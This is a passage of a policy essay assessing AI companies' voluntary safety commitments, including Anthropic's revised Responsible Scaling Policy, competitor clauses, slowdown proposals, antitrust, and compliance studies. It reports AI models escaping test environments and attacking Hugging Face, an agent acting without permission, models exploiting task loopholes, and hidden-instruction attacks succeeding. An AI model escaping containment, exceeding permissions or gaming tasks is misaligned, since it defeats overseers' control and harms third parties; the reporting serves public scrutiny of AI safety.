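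Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise in March 2025. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the missing definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

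On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the pause commitment. The policy now lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, including at least its existing ASL-3 protections. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer promises to do alone. Security against theft by states moved to this second list.

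Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

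Critics of self-regulation have strong evidence for their fourth premise. The company that invented the pause commitment concluded that it couldn't keep one alone. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the prospect of careless rivals was enough to lead it to that conclusion.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Neither condition covers the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one can't show that its model is safe.

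GovAI notes that Anthropic has changed its default. The company used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters because, in the assurance game, two sincere companies with the old kind of policy would both start out careful and have no reason to stop. Under the new kind, two equally sincere companies would both race while each waited for the other to add safeguards first.

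GovAI also criticizes the change for what the public loses. A company would have faced scrutiny and possibly regulation if it broke a pause commitment, and would have sent a credible warning if it paused. A published report that finds unacceptable risk but justifies release anyway will not have the same effect. GovAI worries that other companies will treat the change as an excuse, and thinks Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

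Its partial defence is that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Instead, it admitted the problem. GovAI had already doubted that the company would pause, and it values the new Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic goes ahead and cover some models it uses only internally. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable but thinks Anthropic should still answer for breaking a promise.

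The defence convincingly justifies Anthropic's candour, because legislators are better off knowing that a company won't stop than relying on a promise it won't keep. But candour doesn't reduce the risk, so it can't make the policy sufficient.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July, which improved it but did not restore the commitment. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's mission, request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to. The company's non-binding goals have also produced some real work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological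 weapons filters, about three months early.

### What other companies do about careless rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, made their safeguards depend on competitors, through clauses in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
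| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, except in the two cases where it promises to delay | Go ahead without the stronger safeguards it recommends to the industry, while keeping its existing ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, if it announces this, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival |
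| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some protections itself |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. It requires a confirmed release by a rival, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause needed only the prospect of a dangerous model. OpenAI must also stay safer than that rival, but this minimum drops if the rival's standards are low, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest, since a general lack of cooperation is enough. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has found that four companies weakened their pause commitments.

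The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible for misuse, where an attacker can switch from one model to another. If anyone can get help with a weapon from an unguarded model, strict filters on a second model prevent little harm and drive away customers. The reasoning doesn't work when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model. Suppose two companies each run an independent 10% risk of such an accident. The chance of at least one accident is 19%. If one company makes its model completely safe, the chance falls to 10%, even if the other changes nothing. A company's safeguards against losing control are therefore useful even when its rival is careless. The best remaining argument for loosening them is Anthropic's, that a careful company will lose its influence if it falls behind.

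### The pace of AI development

Technology often changes faster than the rules for it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

The best recent measurement comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.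 Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, a statute that takes two years to pass has to deal with almost four years' worth of progress at the old pace, and a company that takes six months to revise its policy has to deal with almost one year's worth. Companies therefore still adapt faster than legislatures, as their defenders claim, but they fall behind too. Better tests take longer, even though the models they apply to are arriving sooner. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

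Anthropic's repeated changes to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research show how hard it is for a voluntary rule to keep up. The company added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged it again in February 2026 and redefined it in April and July. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the lower threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing it would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold. Removing the lower one mattered less in practice than the timing suggests, because Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its stronger future models.

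Under the July definition, a model can cross the threshold if AI progress doubles and AI itself plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below that, and 2 is well inside its confidence interval. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet the definition but had not classified any current model as meeting it. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that the company also admitted it had recognised past accelerations only after they happened. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part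 of its safety policy.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It doesn't require a pause unless one of the two conditions for delay also holds.

Speed affects the incentives as well as the rules. Companies choose between care and racing repeatedly, and this repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company in the first table stays careful until the other races, and then races for ever. If both stay careful, each earns 3 in every round. A company that races first earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. Staying careful is the better choice as long as a company values each round at least half as much as the one before.

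But if today's model helps to build tomorrow's, racing alone for one round could be worth far more than 4. If that payoff rises to 6, restraint holds only if companies value each round at least three quarters as much as the one before. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter racing rises from above 4 to above 12. If a single win could settle the contest, there would be no later round in which to punish the winner. Slow rules are then a problem for both legislatures and companies, but faster progress also gives companies more reason to break the rules they wrote.

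### Whether safety can pay for itself

Amodei's answer to this argument is the "race to the top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) illustrates with hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, according to Amodei, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

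The record supports part of this argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on the idea. Anthropic's conduct is more disputed. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed choices that count against the company, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and version 3.0 itself. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices made for safety or principle, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

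Both lists can be accurate. Competition for talent and good publicity spreads practices that are visible and fairly easy to copy, such as publishing a framework. Customers will also pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes or is harder to hack, because they benefit directly. But a customer who pays extra to make a pandemic less likely shares the benefit with everyone on Earth. Hardly any customer will pay what that safety is worth, so the race to the top is weakest for the dangers that matter most in this argument.

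Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better when a company is ahead, because it can then do more to push others to raise their standards, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has to race to gain the influence it hopes to use to make racing safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that this draws rivals into both the race to raise standards and the race to build AI, and that even the "top" is woefully inadequate. Amodei does not present the strategy as enough by itself, and the same post quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

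### Agreed slowdowns and antitrust law

If competition keeps companies from slowing down alone, they could try to slow down together. This was a fringe idea until 2026, when the heads of the leading companies publicly endorsed it. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

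On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

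The order makes sense in terms of the two games. Outside evaluators can tell each company whether its rivals are really being careful, and in an assurance game that information could be enough to keep them all careful. In a prisoner's dilemma it would only make cheating easier to detect, and somebody would still have to punish it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Others distrusted the source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warned that an agreed slowdown would protect established companies from newcomers. METR's data show that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier in the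 same weeks that its chief executive called for restraint. A company in either game would keep racing until it had an agreement, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but it does show that a call to slow down changes little by itself.

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from jointly limiting what they offer customers. On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the chief executives' public replies to Amodei and the July statement, whose signatories had complained of "intense competitive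 pressure not to unilaterally slow". A court would first have to decide whether a set of public endorsements amounts to an agreement, which is far from obvious.

The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", not to a company slowing down by itself (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). If the plaintiffs are right, the law allows a company to be careful alone, which puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors, but forbids the agreement that could remove that disadvantage.

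How much antitrust law prevents depends on what companies want to agree on. Sharing a test method or a warning about a dangerous flaw doesn't limit what anyone sells, but a joint pause does, so the article in Lawfare treats a pause as the hardest case. American courts condemn some agreements outright and judge others by their effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". Another Lawfare article proposes that federal agencies announce that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

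Altman seems right about common tests and outside evaluators, so the antitrust risk is a poor excuse for delaying them. Limits on the pace of development are more likely to need government help. Even a complete antitrust exemption would only allow willing companies to make a deal. It wouldn't bind a company that stayed out and gained an advantage by racing while the others slowed down, so some proposals would make membership of a common body compulsory.

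## Whether AI companies have kept their promises

Critics of self-regulation predict that competition will lead AI companies to keep promises that cost them little and neglect or withdraw the expensive ones. Defenders expect companies to keep even expensive promises, because breaking a public promise damages a company's reputation. By late 2026, the companies had a long enough record to test both predictions, although most people who measured it had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

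### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the fullest check of the 2023 commitments and gave the 16 signatories an average score of 53%. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest.

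Two people applying the same criteria disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether a company had shown that it kept its promises. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average scores for each commitment vary more than most of the company scores.

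| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% (17% in the paper's summary) |

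The two figures for security differ because the summary lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among eleven companies with a zero, while the detailed results give it full marks. That would leave ten zeros, but security comes last either way.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have guarded its model weights closely, said nothing and scored zero for security. It might have had a good reason for its silence, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to score two of the three security points, so the others could probably have said more.

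A company that promised to report publicly breaks that promise by not reporting. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported their safety tests. Some of the other eleven may have had an excuse, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model and the original text of the commitments didn't cover weaker models. Even so, this is the study's best evidence that companies broke a promise, and it fits the prediction that they keep the promises that are profitable to keep.

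The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images but still got all four points for the promise to mark such content, which added 13 percentage points to their totals.

In an earlier check described by Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories directly about their progress, which partly gets around the problem of silence. Six replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and public reporting. The replies had mostly the same gaps as the public record, though they were brief.

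Disclosure does not seem to have improved since. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic measure of what AI companies publish about their main models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a change in method, because the researchers added indicators and companies, including xAI, which scored 14. The 2025 average is close to the 2023 average of 37.

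### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. This promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Sixteen companies made the promise originally, and four more joined later.

In March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Some were very recent, as another METR list from about a month after the deadline had only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia. The count was still twelve that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the other eight signatories failed to honour their commitment.

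| Signatories | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Published a safety framework |
| IBM | Summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | Published a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Published nothing |

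At least two of the last group, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The deadline apparently prompted companies that were already willing to publish a framework to do so. Those that missed it faced no consequences, and none of them published one during the rest of 2025.

IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, far above the members of the Frontier Model Forum. But it hasn't published the document it promised in Seoul, which was meant to explain what it would do if one of its models became dangerous.

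Of the two parts of the promise, publishing a framework was easier than committing to pause development. Only eight of the twenty signatories (40%) had frameworks with conditions for halting development, according to a count METR made before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores were low, but companies could do much better by adopting what their rivals already do. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

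None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a separate domestic pledge to assess models for safety before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation. As with the White House scores, companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

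### The AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index judge whether a company's safety practices are good enough, regardless of what it promised. The July 2026 edition, the fourth and latest, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from public sources and from a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

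The table shows the results alongside the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
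| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, while the institute was adding two indicators and a new reviewer. xAI's drop is too large to dismiss in this way, but xAI also declined to answer the survey for the first time, which may account for part of the drop.

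Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, which is the most important finding for self-regulation. The reviewers object that companies can now relax their rules when competitors don't follow similar ones. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Companies can weaken a promise without breaking it, which makes compliance scores look better than they should. If a company drops a pause commitment before any model triggers it, anyone who compares its conduct with its current policy will find no violation. But a company with a weaker promise can still pause, as OpenAI did when it stopped some training for two weeks in 2026.

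Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators also reward companies for doing what the institute wants, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Both belong to a domain with ten indicators, so with equal weights they would make up about a thirtieth of the overall grade. The choice of reviewers probably matters more, because a panel less worried about losing control of AI might not have given six companies an F for existential safety.

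The finding about pause commitments depends much less on who the reviewers were, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It said that customers can adapt such a model and add the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. If anything, a developer that can't withdraw a model after release has more reason to say beforehand what would stop it from releasing one.

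The most serious weakness, which the institute admits, is that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure and has to assume that official reports are true. Wang and colleagues' study has the same problem. Both studies rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google highest, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both reward companies for publishing.

The reviewers came closest to measuring decoupling in their assessment of whistleblowing. The institute scored the companies' written policies on 29 items, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each averaged between 4.7 and 5.7 out of 10. The reviewers then compared policies with track records and found mismatches at four companies, the sharpest at Meta. Meta had won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former policy director from promoting a memoir about the company and fines her $50,000 for each breach. Meta says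 she violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. The dispute isn't about AI safety, but an employee thinking of reporting a dangerous model would surely take note of it.

### Promises kept, late, disputed and broken

Individual cases show things that the averages hide, including what companies say when someone challenges them.

In May 2025, Anthropic kept a promise that it could have found a reason to break. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons. The company wasn't sure that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it but couldn't clearly rule this out, so it turned on the safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later it withdrew its promise to pause, which would have been much more expensive to keep. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which danger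 grows gradually without any single step setting off an alarm.

OpenAI has kept its promise on testing, but the tests came late. The White House commitments cover red-teaming, with help from independent experts, for major public releases. OpenAI disclosed in its reply to the institute's survey that outsiders finished their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". This didn't break the promise, which covers only public releases. But a model that can attack computer systems or escape control is dangerous as soon as employees start to use it. According to the institute, no other company disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use.

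The commitments had no independent judge, so each company decided for itself whether it had complied. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information on risks by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues rejected this because the commitment was to share information beyond what is public. Based on other evidence, they still gave Meta three of the four points for information sharing. They also rejected a claim by Salesforce that cited its reward programme for people who find security flaws but did not say that the programme covers AI systems. Neither company necessarily meant to mislead anyone.

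Mistral's failure to publish a framework is the clearest broken promise. In its reply about open models, as Axios reported it, Mistral defended its approach to safety but did not mention the Seoul commitment. It does some of what a framework would require, though. Before releasing its Large 4 model in October 2026, Mistral said it would let security experts and government authorities test a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

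Sometimes a company doesn't know whether anyone has crossed its limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract over them. When an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. It is hard to see how the company could be confident of that without knowing what the system did.

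### Models that left their test environments

A company can keep all its promises and still cause harm that they don't cover. In 2023 the companies promised to check their models for dangerous abilities, including using tools and copying themselves. None of the eight commitments deals directly with containing a model during testing. The Seoul text comes somewhat closer to addressing this, because it includes a commitment to assess risks during training "as appropriate".

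OpenAI received the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, but some of its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That same month, the index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence gathered before the attack, and reviewers praised the breadth of its testing.

Mistral reported a milder incident in October. Before the public release of Large 4, Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had expected and prevented this. Cybernews adds that the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models have behaved similarly in tests, and that both companies restrict access to the systems most capable of cyberattacks. The index also mentions an Alibaba agent that acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly.

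OpenAI had the best compliance score but also a serious escape, while Mistral, which had the worst safety grade, says that it stopped one. A high score for keeping promises is therefore weak evidence that a company can prevent escapes. The incidents don't show that Mistral is safer than OpenAI, because OpenAI's models may be better at breaking out, and nobody outside Mistral has confirmed that its containment worked.

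These incidents also show how much outsiders rely on the company to disclose them. Hugging Face could have raised the alarm itself because it was a victim, but a failed escape has no victim, so outsiders will usually learn of it only if the company or one of its employees tells them. There may therefore have been more incidents than those on record.

Tests of finished models show wide differences in how safely they behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in late 2026 that measures how models behave when they work as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its figures. When a task had a loophole that let a model score well without doing the work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited it 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini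 3.8 Flash. In another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a model had to read. The attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against two other Google models, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model.

These results only partly match the rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic do well in both, and xAI does badly in both. But Google's models were among the best in one test and the worst in another, and Nvidia's did very badly even though the company has published a safety framework. Gray Swan develops benchmarks with Nvidia, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against the company.

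### Would companies have done the same anyway?

Even a promise that a company kept may not have changed what the company did. The AI companies had other reasons to test their models and publish the results, including pressure from customers, employees and legislators. Measuring a promise's effect requires estimating what the company would have done without it, and none of the scores above includes such an estimate. When Wang and colleagues used an automated search for evidence, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing.

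Their results suggest that this happened. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, and the researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped its members to comply, but companies that already cared about safety were also more likely to found or join it.

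The Seoul commitments allow a better test because they had a deadline. Twelve companies had frameworks within weeks of it, and the number stayed at twelve until the end of the year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were early adopters and would almost certainly have had frameworks without Seoul, but the summit could have prompted the other nine. The timing suggests that it did prompt several of them, since frameworks would probably have kept appearing if customers or general concern about AI had been the main cause.

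A comparison with companies that didn't sign weakly supports the same conclusion. Of the nine companies in the index, seven signed in Seoul, and five of those have a framework. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign and have no framework. But two companies are too few to prove anything, and both are Chinese. China already requires public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before release, mainly to control content, so Chinese companies have had less need for frameworks of their own.

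Since 2025, laws have made it harder to isolate the effect of voluntary promises. California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in 2027. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so those improvements can't count as evidence that voluntary promises work. But the laws also built on the companies' own frameworks, so the promises may have their largest effect, through these laws, on companies that never made them.

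The promises probably got companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia to write down a policy sooner than they otherwise would have. They probably had little effect on the leading companies, which had already started, or on the companies that ignored them. There is much less evidence that the promises changed expensive decisions. When a promise would have delayed a valuable model, the leading companies have tended to rewrite the promise, which is closer to what critics of self-regulation predicted than to what its defenders predicted.

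The White House accord of September 2026 may provide a cleaner test. Its signatories agreed to outside auditors, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. The index provides an unusually clear baseline, since it found in June that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. If most of the developers have auditors in January, the accord and the pressure behind it will deserve much of the credit. But because the White House set the deadline, even that result would be little evidence of what companies do without outside pressure.

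## How voluntary rules can give cover for harmful practices

A company's promise that changes nothing does harm mainly when legislators, customers or journalists take it seriously and stop asking about a practice they would otherwise have challenged. The public is then worse off than if the company had promised nothing.

### What counts as cover

A safety measure gives cover when it shields a harmful practice from scrutiny without reducing the harm. If it removes part of the harm, it can give cover only for the rest. Cover is harder to prove than a broken promise, because proving it also requires estimating how much scrutiny there would have been without the measure.

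A safety policy can fail without giving cover for harmful practices. OpenAI had a safety policy when its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the policy didn't spare the company from scrutiny. AI Central, a commentary blog, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, the day after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House accord.

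Giving cover is also different from hypocrisy. A hypocritical company knowingly breaks the rule it promotes, though the rule gives no cover if nobody believed the company. But an honest company can give cover by accident. Suppose it sincerely believes that its filters stop nearly every request for help with a weapon, when they stop only half. If a regulator relies on that belief and drops its own tests, the filters give cover for the requests that get through.

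Voluntary rules can give cover for harmful practices even when the company means well. The victims are no better off for the company's good intentions, and proof of intent tends to come too late to help them. For example, much of what the public knows about the cigarette makers' intentions in the 1950s comes from internal documents that surfaced in the 1990s. Some people would reserve the word "cover" for deliberate deception, because otherwise it seems to accuse sincere people of something shameful. Intent still matters when a court decides whether to punish a company for fraud.

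### Policies that leave practice unchanged

Decoupling, the gap between an organisation's policy and its practice, is the simplest way voluntary rules can give cover for harmful practices. Outsiders can read a policy but can't see most of a company's daily work, so they reward the policy, and the company can benefit without changing what it does.

In AI, researchers first debated this problem under the name "ethics washing". In the late 2010s, many technology companies published ethical principles for AI, and some set up ethics boards. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethics had become the easy alternative to law, and that companies could shop around for whichever principles suited them. Wagner still thought an ethics code could be taken seriously if it met certain conditions, including independent outside oversight and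 a clear statement of what happens when the code conflicts with the law.

Some evidence suggests that a code of ethics alone changes little. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, but their answers did not differ measurably from the others'. The experiment tested only whether reading a code changes decisions, however. A safety framework also assigns people to run tests and may give someone the power to stop a release.

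The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that drafted the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. In 2019 he complained that the industry-dominated group had softened proposed "red lines" into "critical concerns". One of those red lines concerned state scoring of citizens. This looks like a clear case of ethics washing, although the soft guidelines did not stop the EU from banning social scoring in its AI Act in 2024.

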